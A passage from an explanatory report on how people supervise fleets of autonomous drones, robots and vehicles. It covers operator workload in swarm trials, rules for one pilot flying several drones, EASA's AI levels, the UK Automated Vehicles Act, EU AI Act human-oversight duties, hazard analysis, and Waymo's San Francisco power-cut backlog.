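*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robots that learn tasks with occasional human help, makes a similar estimate from measurements of one robot. Ten robots would keep a shared operator busy 8.5 to 30.8 percent of the time, depending on the task. The paper notes that these averages set no upper limit on how many robots call at once or how long they wait. At 30.8 percent, about a quarter of calls would come while the operator was already helping another robot, assuming the robots' problems are independent.

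Problems often share a cause. If a storm makes all twenty medicine drones request help at once, and the supervisor needs a minute for each, the last one waits 19 minutes. *Reverse to Advance* suggests pausing a robot until the operator is free, which works for an arm on a bench. A drone that pauses in the air still uses its battery, so it needs to be able to land without the supervisor's help. The rule about landing at an approved site therefore matters even more when the fleet has a supervisor, because she is least able to help during a storm.

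### One commander and a hundred robots

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Their evidence comes from the last field exercise of OFFSET, a DARPA programme on military robot swarms. In November 2021, small drones and ground robots searched a mock town for coded tags that stood for people, weapons and information, while a commander directed them through a virtual-reality headset.

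The commander seldom steered a robot. The team prepared a plan before each session, and the commander started its phases one by one. For anything new, the commander gave an order such as "survey this building", and software chose suitable robots nearby. The robots planned their own routes, and drones flew back by themselves when their batteries ran low.

Every five seconds, an algorithm estimated the commander's workload from measurements such as heart rate, breathing and speech. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 percent) counted as overload, and these were very unevenly spread. The paper gives 3.2 percent, which is apparently the ratio of overload estimates to normal ones rather than their share of the total.

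| Session in November 2021 | Robots available | Share of estimates in overload |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11th, 3 pm, in a hotel | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 11th, 4:30 pm, in a hotel | 26 simulated | 0% |
| 13th, 2:30 pm | 74 real, 20 simulated | 2.2% |
| 16th, 10 am, with important visitors | 91 real, 30 simulated | 7.7% |
| 18th, 1:30 pm, with two commanders | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0% (one commander measured) |

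The number of robots does not explain these results. The highest share of overload came in a session with 26 simulated robots, and the next session had the same number but no overload, although it had a different commander. The longest spell of overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds on the 17th, while the team was restarting the system with 30 simulated robots after trouble with the radio network.

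Later that day, in strong wind, some drones began falling almost as soon as they launched. The commander's display was not receiving the robots' positions, so about six minutes passed between the launch and the first attempt to call the drones back, a delay that even a commander with no other tasks would have faced.

The workload figures are rough. Commanders could not wear an eye tracker with the headset, so the researchers filled in visual workload with an average from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. An average cannot show when a commander had too much to watch, which is a serious gap because the job is largely watching. Stress, however, seems to have raised the estimates of physical workload, which would make the commanders look busier than they were.

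The trials had only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system over four years. In the measured sessions, neither alone deployed more than 100 robots, excluding simulated ones, which cannot block each other's way. Other people changed batteries, watched for danger and passed on instructions about what to search. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), also from the OFFSET programme, describes five human roles around a swarm, including an engineer who monitored the network and the health of individual robots. The trials show that an expert with a support crew can direct about a hundred highly automated robots, but not that one ordinary operator could do so safely above a public street.

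### How regulators approve one-to-many flights

*Applying for approval to conduct one-to-many RPA operations* (2024), from the Australian aviation regulator CASA, defines a one-to-many operation as one pilot centrally controlling several remotely piloted aircraft, typically from one ground station and along preset paths. Examples in CASA's *Flying multiple drones at once* include crop spraying and light shows. CASA approval takes several months.

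A US federal rule bars one person from operating several drones at once, according to ASSURE (2021), a research alliance that works for the aviation regulator. Operators can request a waiver. PwC Consulting's *多数機同時運航 海外調査レポート* (2025), a Japanese survey of foreign practice, compares several countries' rules as of March 2025.

| Country | How one pilot could get to fly several drones |
| --- | --- |
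| United States | By obtaining a waiver or, for paid deliveries, an exemption |
| Canada | Without a special certificate for up to five drones within sight; with one for any flight beyond sight |
| Australia | By case-by-case approval, with a risk assessment |
| Ireland | By using the European risk assessment, according to operators |
| Germany | Not by using that risk assessment alone, according to operators |

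The risk assessment, SORA, comes from JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities that develops common rules for drones. Ireland and Germany can disagree about it because its designers had single aircraft in mind. It can rate each of twenty flights as acceptable even if the same tired pilot is the safeguard for all of them.

*SORA Methodology for Multi-UAS Airframe Inspections in an Airport* (Martinez, Sanchez-Cuevas and colleagues, 2021) applies SORA to two drones that photograph a parked cargo plane. Each drone had its own area, a tether and a separate crew of three, and a coordinator would stop one drone if the other had an emergency. These precautions make the operation look much more like two single-drone flights, which suits SORA, but they require seven people for two drones. SORA covers injuries to third parties on the ground and in the air, and damage to critical infrastructure.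 The paper puts collisions between the two drones under injuries in the air, although neither drone carries anyone.

JARUS has since published guidance on simultaneous flights. The guidance covers drones that fly in relation to each other and drones that fly independently, according to Unmanned Airspace's *New JARUS document CS-UAS Annex B supports multiple simultaneous unmanned operations*. EU Drone Port's *Management of Multiple Simultaneous UA Flight Operation* gives light shows and lifting heavy loads together as examples of the first kind. The distinction matters because drones in a formation are close enough to hit each other, but the pilot can watch them as one group. A pilot overseeing twenty separate deliveries has to keep track of twenty places, though the drones may never come near each other.

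In March 2025, Japan issued guidelines for operating multiple drones at once. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Japan creates new guidelines for the simultaneous operation of multiple UAS*, an operator has to define everyone's role in advance, share information about near misses, and plan for events such as fatigue and lost communication. The plan must include measures to prevent each event and to recover from it. For fatigue, an operator might limit shift lengths and keep a second pilot ready to take over. NEDO (2025), a Japanese technology agency, added an optional checklist for flights over sites closed to the public, though completing it does not guarantee approval.

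In June 2026 Japan removed its cap on the number of drones per pilot. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Japan revises guidance for simultaneous drone operations*, the change requires operators to verify that their safety measures still work as the number gradually rises.

### A fixed ratio or a demonstrated capacity?

A fixed ratio, such as five drones per pilot, is easy to enforce because an inspector only has to count. It also limits the damage from a failure that nobody foresaw. If a pilot faints, at most five drones lose supervision, however many she could normally handle. The ratio also doesn't depend on tests designed by a company that saves money by assigning more drones to each pilot.

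The number of drones is a poor measure of workload. DroneLife's *NASA Working Group Targets Autonomous Multi-Aircraft UAS Operations* (2026) reports that a NASA-sponsored group found in its research that communication demands affected workload and performance more than the number of drones did. The size of the area and the density of other air traffic matter too. The OFFSET commanders told Adams and colleagues that talking to people outside the virtual world added to their workload.

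Lacher, quoted by UST Media, points out that an air traffic controller with 15 flights is managing a single piece of airspace, whereas a pilot whose drones are in several places may have to follow a different radio frequency for each. A limit of five drones per pilot would allow five drones on five frequencies but forbid six spraying the same field.

The alternative is to let each operator demonstrate how many drones one pilot can handle. Ljungren and McLaughlin (2024), in *Automation Enabling Multiple UAS at the Same Time (Safely and Legally)*, describe how their project did this for flights beyond the pilot's sight. The team first identified every task that needed the pilot's attention, then automated as many as it could. For example, a drone with a low battery flies to a safe landing zone, and one that detects another aircraft descends to avoid it. The team then calculated the maximum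 number of drones per pilot from the remaining tasks and checked it in simulations and flight tests with pilots of varying ability.

Most of the hazards the team found also exist when a pilot flies one drone beyond sight. The main new hazard was that a pilot with divided attention would make a mistake or fail to act. The team added visual and audible alerts, and a supervisor who can take over a pilot's drones, which partly addresses the worry about fainting. But both authors work in the drone industry, and the paper does not say how many drones the tests supported.

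A capacity test can also miss the most important moments, when several agents need help at once. In the example with twenty drones, three or more need help together in only about 0.1 percent of minutes, or about once in 17 hours. A two-hour test would probably not include such a minute, so the testers have to stage one. They should also stage a shared failure, such as a lost network, because it can affect every drone at once.

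Changes in fleet size are also worth testing. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people short clips of simulated drones and asked which colour of drone had disappeared. When a clip had at least eight more drones than the one before, people were less accurate than when the number had stayed the same. After a small decrease, they tended to report a workload equal to or higher than when the number had stayed the same, which suggests that some of the earlier strain lingered. Real supervision involves much more than spotting a missing drone, but a pilot who suddenly takes over a colleague's eight drones may well do worse than one who started the day with the same total.

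Demonstrated capacity is the better basis for the limit, provided the tests include these bad moments. The approval can then state a maximum number of drones for a particular system, area and type of work. An inspector can still check the limit by counting the drones, and the operator has to present new evidence to raise it.

### Teams in an emergency

In a flood or a large fire, several people and several agents share the work, and their roles change with the situation. In Yanco and Drury's command patterns, either the people or the robots resolve conflicting orders. Who resolves them may change within minutes during an emergency, for instance when the coordinator loses radio contact.

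Suppose a fire officer has a drone watching a roof that may collapse, and a medic orders the same drone to fetch oxygen. The developer could have the drone follow the newest order. That is easy to program and verify, but the fire officer may lose her view of the roof just as she sends people inside. Following the higher-ranked person works within one service, but the fire and ambulance services may not share a ranking. The first user could instead keep the drone until she releases it. This protects the view of the roof, but someone who forgets about a drone could hold it all night. A time limit would fix that, as long as the drone warns the user before the time runs out.

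Handing over a role is another weak point. At the end of a shift, one coordinator passes twenty drones to another. Each drone can record who is in charge and obey only that person, so exactly one person controls it at any moment. But if the radio drops the message confirming the change, the two coordinators may not know which of them is in charge. It is safer for the first coordinator to keep watching until she receives confirmation, because at worst two people will watch the same drone. If she leaves as soon as she sends the request, nobody may be watching it.

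The OFFSET session with two commanders showed some of these difficulties on a small scale. The commanders divided the town into east and west, but neither could see the other's orders until they were sent. One felt that sharing the work made it easier, while the other found it harder, partly because it was unclear whose order had caused an event near the boundary.

The developer also has to predict how people will behave. Abeywickrama and colleagues contrast the theory that all behaviour is a response to a stimulus with the idea of joint action, in which people coordinate in space and time to bring about a change. On the first view, a medic who hears a drone's alarm looks up, but on the second she may ignore it because she can see a boat crew already dealing with the drone. If the specification required her to respond to every alarm, this sensible teamwork would count as a failure.

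Security raises a similar conflict. Abeywickrama and colleagues argue that a specification for disaster relief has to cover both technical protection, such as encryption, and trust between the people who share information. If volunteers in a boat have no login, encryption hides the drones' landing sites from them. A coordinator who trusts the volunteers may then read out the locations over an open radio channel, so the encryption no longer keeps them secret.

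### Turning social and ethical rules into checks

Abeywickrama and colleagues want specifications for emergencies to include social, legal, ethical, empathic and cultural (SLEEC) requirements. They want developers to consider these during design instead of adding them afterwards, and to allow for different kinds of emergencies and the different people who respond to them.

Some of these requirements can become formal rules. Suppose a drone must stop filming within ten seconds if a casualty objects. A first attempt in temporal logic might be

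G(objection → F[0,10] ¬filming)

but a drone satisfies this if it stops for one second and then starts again. Requiring it never to film again would be too strict, because the casualty may change her mind. A better version is

G(objection → F[0,10] (¬filming W consent))

which keeps the camera off until she consents.

Suppose a second rule requires the drone to send a medic live video within ten seconds of a request. If the casualty objects and the medic asks for video a minute later, no controller can obey both rules. Software can find this contradiction, but people have to decide which rule takes priority. They might allow filming without consent once the medic declares that the casualty's life is in danger, and otherwise have the drone refuse the medic's request.

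Even then, the proof covers only objections that the drone detects. A casualty who turns her face away may be objecting or may be in pain. Empathic and cultural rules are often harder still to verify. A developer can require a drone to stay 20 metres from a covered body and check that it does, but whether that distance shows enough respect depends on the family and the place.

### Finding failures that no single member causes

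A team can have an accident even when every member does what the specification requires. The hazard analysis in Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* is useful here because it examines control as well as failed components. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, maps who controls what, and asks how each command could be dangerous. A command could be given when it is unsafe, not given when it is needed, given too early, too late or in the wrong order, stopped too soon, or continued too long.

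When several people and programs share control, the analyst also has to consider how their commands combine. In the launch area at the OFFSET exercise, for example, people walked among the parked drones to change batteries while the commander launched drones from a room with no view of the area. In some sessions the system controlled real and simulated drones together, and the software would assign either kind to a task. One commander told Adams and colleagues about having to pick out simulated drones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew outside.

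Suppose the crew has agreed to enter the launch area only while the commander is using simulated drones. The commander orders a survey and leaves the choice of drones to the software. The software picks the nearest drone with the right camera, which is a real one next to a crew member. The crew kept to the agreement, the commander gave an ordinary order, and the software chose a suitable drone. The danger comes from making the crew's safety depend on the type of drone while letting the software choose the drone without regard to type.

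| | Crew stays out | Crew enters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software may choose real drones | Normal flying | A drone may take off beside someone |
| Software may choose only simulated drones | The real drones stand idle | The crew can work safely |

A lock would protect the crew more reliably than a rule that they announce when they are entering the launch area. Under that rule, if the commander orders a launch just before hearing the announcement, a drone may take off after the crew has entered, even though everyone followed the rule. Instead, the crew could carry a key that has to be in its slot before any real drone can start its motors. The developer can then verify the lock, and safety no longer depends on what the commander believes about the launch area.

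Danger can also arise when neither of two team members acts. Suppose software sends a fresh drone when one runs low on battery, unless a person has taken over the drone manually. A coordinator takes over the drone above the unstable roof and still expects the software to replace it. When its battery runs low, the drone flies home, no other drone comes, and the fire officer loses her view. Checking the coordinator and the software separately would not reveal this gap unless the analyst also asked what each relies on the other to do.

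The number of command combinations grows quickly. Five members with three commands each have 15 commands, and if each command is either given or not, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations. Analyzing two commands at a time reduces this to 105 pairs with four combinations each, or 420 in total. That number is manageable, but a pairwise analysis can miss an accident that requires three particular decisions. The analyst also has to map every controller, including the allocation software, which is easy to overlook because people rarely think of it as giving commands.

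Records from real operations can show which combinations occur, if they identify who gave each order. In the OFFSET session with two commanders, the log did not record which commander issued each order. After a collision near the boundary between east and west, an investigator could not have told from that log whether one commander had given two conflicting orders or each had given one.

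## How do regulators classify systems, and what does each class have to show?

Regulators classify autonomous systems to try to settle in advance who is responsible for an accident. Most choose the class based on the human's role. Few rules depend on the number of agents, and the main exceptions are the special approvals a pilot needs to fly several drones at once.

### Who holds authority in European aviation

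The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, classifies systems by how much authority the user keeps, meaning how far the user can make decisions without the system's approval. EASA set out this scheme in a March 2024 concept paper as non-binding guidance.

| Level | What the system does | The person's authority | An example from EASA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1A, augmentation | Helps the person gather or analyse information | Full | A display that points out other aircraft |
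| 1B, assistance | Helps the person choose what to do | Full | A program that suggests where to divert |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts automatically under the person's direction | Full | An assistant that configures the aircraft for landing |
| 2B, collaboration | Makes some decisions itself, under supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A, safeguarded | Decides and acts, with a person who can override it | Limited, after an alert | A drone fleet with one supervisor |
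| 3B, non-supervised | Decides and acts with nobody involved | Not applicable | A fully autonomous flight |

The boundaries at levels 2 and 3 depend on when the person can intervene. At 2A she can cross-check every decision and step in on every action. At 2B she can still step in on every action, but the system makes some decisions relatively independently, and she and the system can reassign tasks during the flight. At 3A she can override only selected decisions, when safety or security requires it. EASA treats the person as accountable throughout levels 1 and 2, and left accountability at level 3 for later guidance.

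Suppose the medicine drone has learned from images to judge landing sites. If it ranks the sites and a remote pilot picks one and lands the drone, it is at level 1B. If the pilot picks the site and watches while the drone lands itself, it is at 2A. If she does other work until an alarm sounds, it is at 3A, although the camera and the learned model are the same in all three cases.

A developer could try to get a lower or higher level by choosing which task to classify. EASA therefore tells developers to classify the main task that the person and the system share, and not to split the system into small functions. If several levels fit, the highest applies, and a developer who is unsure between levels should assume the higher one.

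The boundary between levels 1 and 2 is somewhat unclear. In one passage of the concept paper, EASA says the person carries out all actions at level 1, but in a later note it allows automatic actions at level 1 and says they don't affect the level. Yet EASA also puts a system at 2A if it automatically carries out a decision the person made. A program that flies a diversion the pilot has just accepted could fit either level, so it goes to 2A under the rule about doubt.

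The 2024 scheme covers only systems that use machine learning, which it classifies by human role. A drone that follows hand-written rules gets no AI level, even if nobody supervises it, and goes through the conventional process.

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues that people must remain the sole decision-makers and warns against rules that could seem to grant AI even limited operational authority. That position would rule out 2B and everything above it on the scale. The association's case is strongest where a pilot is present and has time to decide, and weaker for a drone whose radio link has failed, because the drone still has to land and no person can choose the site.

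### What evidence each level adds

At 1A, EASA sets no new requirements for explanation or human factors, because the pilot uses the system much like existing displays. From 1B upwards, the developer has to provide explanations that help the user judge whether a suggestion is appropriate. For example, a suggested diversion might come with the source of its weather data, since two sources can disagree. The developer also has to choose how much detail to give and when, because a full account of the reasoning may help during cruise but be useless in the last minute before landing.

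This requirement is demanding if the certifier takes it literally, because explanations can persuade doctors without making them better judges of a suggestion, and the same may be true of pilots. A developer would need to give pilots some bad suggestions and show that they reject more of them with the explanations than without.

At 2A, the system must report what it is doing early enough for the person to veto it. At 2B, the developer must show that the system can work as a partner. For example, a pilot under stress may fixate on one runway when another would be safer. EASA expects the system to detect the poor choice, propose the alternative with reasons, and handle a refusal. The system must also share its assessment of the situation with the pilot and accept changes to how they divide tasks. If they communicate in ordinary language, it must detect misunderstandings on either side.

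EASA expects the person's job to change greatly at level 3A, because she must be able to override a system she has not been watching. At level 3B there is no user in the operation, so the requirements for explanations to the user and for her working conditions no longer apply. Engineers and accident investigators still need explanations, and the system must still record data for them. EASA expects its work on level 3 to increase the total number of objectives, so removing the person is unlikely to make approval easier.

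Learning assurance is EASA's name for the work that shows that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected, and that the result performs well enough on data it has not met before. For the landing camera, the developer would:

1. define the conditions in which the camera must work, such as daylight and light rain;
2. collect images that represent those conditions, and split them into separate sets for training, for tuning and for the final test;
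3. measure the error rate on the test images, and check that small changes to an image or bad conditions do not upset the result;
4. build a monitor that detects when the camera is outside its conditions.

The safety assessment cannot simply use the measured error rate, since the model may do worse in service. EASA asks for a margin, and for the more critical systems a bound on how much worse it could be. One standard way to get a bound is Hoeffding's inequality. If the model misjudges a share e of n independent test images, then with 95 percent confidence its true error rate is at most

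e + √(ln 20 / 2n)

A measured error rate of 2 percent on about 15,000 images gives a bound of 3 percent. Narrowing the margin from one percentage point to a tenth of a point takes about 1.5 million images. A hundred frames from one landing do not count as a hundred independent images. The bound also assumes that future landings resemble those in the test.

This helps explain why EASA limits what a learned component may do. Aviation regulators grade components from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to D, where the effects would be minor. EASA will at first accept components that learn from labelled examples only at grades C and D, and those that learn from unlabelled data only at grade D. The model must also be frozen at approval, so the guidance does not cover a drone that adjusts its landing after each delivery.

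Criticality and AI level are separate scales. A 1A display that shows a pilot where other aircraft are could be more critical than a 3A system that photographs crops, if failing to show an aircraft could lead to a collision. The display would need stronger evidence about its learned component than the camera system, but less evidence about its explanations.

### How far the European rules have got

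EASA is turning the guidance into rules in two steps. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal that sets general requirements for trustworthy AI. It covers levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation. Those areas include the design and operation of drones, according to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which defines the whole rulemaking task.

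Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that, as of September, EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal. None of this binds drone developers yet, but they can use the concept paper to see what EASA is likely to ask.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, adding level 3 and more AI techniques, and took comments until 12 August. The newer scheme also has a level 0, which EASA (2026) describes as automated gathering and analysis of information, with no direct user and no link to a decision.

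mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of the third issue, describes two forms of oversight for level 3. In remote oversight, a person steps in when the system alerts her. In delegated oversight, an independent system does the watching that a person would otherwise do. The post also describes a possible reward for systems that make flying safer overall, which could lower the required grade of assurance by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. The 2024 issue allowed no such reduction.

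Approvals at the higher levels may take much longer. Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expected no approvals at level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at 3B before 2050. These dates are for approval, not technical capability, and AI has improved quickly enough that producing the evidence regulators need may now take longer than developing the technology.

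### With or without a user-in-charge

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses fewer classes. A vehicle must first pass a self-driving test, which requires that it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. It travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car whose driver must watch the road therefore fails the test, however well it drives, and the driver remains an ordinary driver in law. EASA would instead give such a system a lower level.

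Vehicles that pass fall into two classes, depending on whether a journey needs a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who is in a position to drive but is not driving.

| Duty | Journey with a user-in-charge | Journey without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How the vehicle drives | The authorised self-driving entity, usually the maker or software developer | The authorised self-driving entity |
| Taking over when asked | The user-in-charge | Nobody in the vehicle |
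| Detecting and handling problems on the way | The vehicle, which may ask the user to take over | A licensed operator |
| Insurance and roadworthiness | Mainly the user-in-charge | Mainly the operator |

While the vehicle drives itself, the user-in-charge has immunity from prosecution for how it drives. If it speeds, the authorised entity is answerable to the regulator. The user-in-charge can lose this immunity by ignoring a demand to take over until the time allowed runs out. They must also stay fit to drive, so they cannot get drunk during the journey.

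The developer must show that the handover demand reaches the user, that she has enough time to take over, and that the car can drive safely in the meantime. The evidence must also show that the car deals safely with a user who does not respond.

A vehicle without a user-in-charge cannot hand control to a person on board. Its operator instead has to show that it is of good repute, has enough money and can oversee the journeys competently. One company may be both the authorised entity and the operator. If a van stops in a tunnel because its software misread a sign, the authorised entity is responsible for the software, and the operator is responsible for finding the van and getting help to it.

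The same safety standard applies to both classes. The government must write a statement of safety principles that aims for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. This standard is higher than the average driver's, because many drivers are not always careful and competent. Companies must share safety information with the regulator, and withholding it or giving false information can be a crime.

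The Act leaves most of the detail to regulations made by ministers. In June 2025 the Department for Transport said it planned to put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027. It also said that small commercial pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services without a safety driver could start from spring 2026. The pilots use a separate permit scheme in the same Act, so a company that runs one may not have shown everything that full authorisation will require.

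### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does not sort systems into levels. It requires the provider of any high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures have to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and detect when it goes wrong;
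- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

The provider must build these measures into the system where technically feasible, or identify measures for the organisation that uses it. The legal commentary *Human oversight of AI systems* (In Principle) concludes from the words "where appropriate" that lawmakers did not intend to force every provider to add built-in constraints or guidance for overseers. A provider that leaves out either should still be ready to explain why it is inappropriate.

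Under the text adopted in 2024, the duty applies from 2 August 2026 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, with a possible earlier start. According to Agent Liability EU (2026), the Council, which represents the member states, broadly accepted the new dates. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that Parliament also supported a delay, but gives 2 August 2027 as the new date for Annex III. Both accounts predate a final law. Unless the delay became law in time, the duty has applied to Annex III systems since August 2026.

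Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply directly to drones, because the Act leaves aircraft to aviation law. Article 108 instead requires the Commission to take Article 14 and the related requirements into account when it makes aviation rules, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response. Article 14 calls for oversight by "natural persons", and a program that imitates a watchful person is not one. Taking the requirement into account may leave EASA some freedom to accept delegated oversight by such a program, but a provider outside aviation could not rely on that freedom.

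Software that dispatches the drones may come under Article 14 directly, because Annex III covers systems that set priorities for sending emergency medical aid. Suppose this software consists of three agents: one ranks the requests, another assigns drones, and the third tells clinics when the drones will arrive. The Act applies to an "AI system" however many agents it contains, so the provider of the package has to make all of it open to oversight.

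That takes more than giving each agent a screen and a stop button. If the first agent ranks a snakebite too low, the second may correctly follow that ranking and send the drone elsewhere. A supervisor who sees only the assignments will find nothing wrong with them, so she also needs to see the ranking and the reasons for it. If she then moves a drone to the snakebite, the second agent may reassign four others to make up for it, and the third may already have sent out the old times. To let her reverse an output, the provider must decide whether a reversal undoes one assignment or also everything that followed from it.

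The provider also needs evidence that the group reaches a safe state after a stop command. Testing each stop button separately does not provide that evidence. If the supervisor stops only the agent that assigns drones, the third agent may keep promising deliveries that nobody has scheduled. If a stop command also tells all twenty drones to land, a dozen may head for the same site.

The duty becomes less clear when the agents come from different companies. Each provider of a high-risk agent has to make its own product open to oversight. A hospital that connects the agents can become a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If merely connecting them counts as neither, nobody may have a clear duty to make the combination open to oversight. Article 14 specifies a number of participants only for certain systems that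 identify people remotely by their faces or other features, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

### Standards for one robot at a time

Laws usually state what a product must achieve, and technical standards describe accepted ways to achieve it. In *AERoS*, Abeywickrama and colleagues reviewed the ISO standards for service robots, including ISO 13482, and for industrial robots, including ISO 10218. They found that these standards deal with individual robots and do not cover safety or similar properties that emerge at the level of a swarm. None of the machine learning guidance they reviewed, including EASA's, was aimed at swarms.

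Standards that certify robots individually can miss limits that apply to the whole swarm. Under the cloakroom requirements, for example, the swarm has to work with up to four objects per square metre, counting both boxes and robots. That allows 64 objects in a room 4 metres square. If the room already holds 50 boxes and 14 robots, adding another robot takes the swarm outside the conditions of its safety case, even though every robot could still have a valid certificate.

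The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 doesn't fill this gap. Its main changes include a new classification of industrial robots, clearer requirements for safety functions, and cybersecurity where it affects safety. It also incorporates rules on protective distance, but none of these additions provides a method for emergent behaviour. The standard also doesn't cover a public cloakroom, because it is for industrial robots.

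Some standards do cover groups of machines. ISO 10218-2 covers robot cells, which can contain several robots, and ISO 11161 covers machines that work together in one manufacturing system. An engineer who puts three robot arms in a cell can list where each can reach, which of them could collide, and which must stop when someone presses the emergency button. ISO 3691-4, on driverless industrial trucks, also applies to the systems that the trucks belong to. These standards suit groups whose layout or traffic somebody has planned, but are much less helpful when the hazard is a jam that forms because twenty roaming robots each made a reasonable choice.

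A proper risk assessment has to cover every hazard, including those of the group, so a developer who ignored a blocked fire exit could not excuse it by pointing to a certificate for each robot. But this general duty comes with no accepted limit on jams and no accepted test for them. In EU law, a product that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements covered by that standard. Without such a standard for swarms, a developer has to argue the group's safety without that presumption, and an assessor has nothing to compare the argument with.

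A standard for swarms could require the developer to state the range of group sizes, so it would not need to fix one number of robots. It could require the developer to test at both ends of that range and at the sizes most likely to cause trouble, then repeat the tests with shared failures such as a lost network. It could also require a new assessment when the operator uses a group size outside that range.

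### One control room, two regimes

The same kind of control room could come under both EASA's levels and the British Act, although no vehicle does. Suppose a medical charity delivers antivenom with twenty drones in the EU and twenty driverless vans in Britain. In each place, one supervisor at an identical desk does other work and responds when a vehicle sends an alert.

| | Drones in the EU | Vans in Britain |
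| --- | --- | --- |
| Class | Level 3A | No user-in-charge |
| Safety standard | No more risk than an equivalent conventional system | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers |
| Evidence about learned components | Data, error rates, margins, stability and monitoring | Enough to show that the van passes the self-driving test; the Act prescribes no method |
| Evidence about the supervisor | Alerts and explanations that let her override a drone | An operator able to detect and deal with problems |
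| Who answers for a bad manoeuvre | Not settled in the 2024 guidance | The authorised self-driving entity |
| Limit on vehicles per supervisor | None in the AI level, though drone rules may add one | None in the Act, though regulations or licences may add one |

The charity would have to do different work for the drones and the vans. For the drones, EASA's guidance describes in detail how to gather data and test the landing camera, but the 2024 version does not cover level 3, and the newer version was still a proposal in 2026. For the vans, the Act sets out more clearly who is responsible for what, and leaves more of the technical evidence to the company and the regulator.

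The regimes also differ if the charity, as a precaution, tells the supervisor to watch one vehicle constantly and be ready to intervene. A drone designed to be used that way would drop to EASA's level 2, and its developer would have to show that the supervisor can follow and veto its decisions. A van watched this way is no longer travelling autonomously under the Act, so it would fall outside the class for which the charity had sought approval.

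If the charity removed nineteen vehicles from each fleet, neither class would change. The remaining drone would still be at level 3A and the remaining van would still have no user-in-charge, but the supervisor could no longer receive two alerts at once. With the full fleets, the charity could test her at the desk with several alerts at once and use much of the result in both countries. Neither the Act nor EASA's 2024 guidance explicitly requires that test.

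## What happens when a system in use no longer fits its category?

Developers and regulators categorize a system before it goes into use, but the category can later become wrong even if nobody changes the software. Agents that regulators approved separately may start to interfere with each other. A person may take on a different role in an emergency, or drift into one through habit. Agents may also gain a way to communicate that the developer assumed they lacked. The evidence in the safety case then no longer describes the system in use.

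### Robotaxis in a power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

A Waymo car drives itself and treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests confirmation from remote staff first. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on one Saturday. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to congestion on some streets. Waymo paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in waves.

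An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen even when every car works as designed. Suppose five staff can together answer ten questions a minute, and the fleet normally sends three. When the power fails, the fleet sends 14. The queue grows by four cars a minute, so after half an hour 120 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a question will wait 12 minutes. In a test of one car at one dark junction, the car would have received a prompt reply and crossed safely.

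The 7,000 crossings are evidence about individual cars. Waymo did not publish the corresponding figures for the fleet, such as how many cars waited, for how long, and how much traffic they held up.

Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment and says they worked in smaller outages. While the fleet was small, the checks made each car more cautious with little drawback. As the fleet grew, the same checks made the cars depend on each other through shared staff, although the cars had no new connections to each other. Waymo is now adjusting the checks to suit its current scale.

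Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others, and that this is hard to clear if remote staff treat each car as independent. Staff who answer questions in the order they arrive may tell a car to proceed when it can't, because the car in front is still waiting for an answer, eighty places further down the queue.

Waymo is giving its cars more information about regional outages so that they cross dark junctions with less hesitation. It also plans to improve its emergency procedures with the city and update its training for first responders, more than 25,000 of whom it had already trained. Giving the cars more information should shorten the queue in the next power cut, but it also removes some human checks, so Waymo needs evidence that the cars cross safely without them.

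It will help less if the cars all send requests about something else, such as rubble on the road. Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), argues that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake might also cut the link to the remote staff. A car that can clear the junction before it waits for an answer would help in both emergencies.

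### Approved separately, unsafe together

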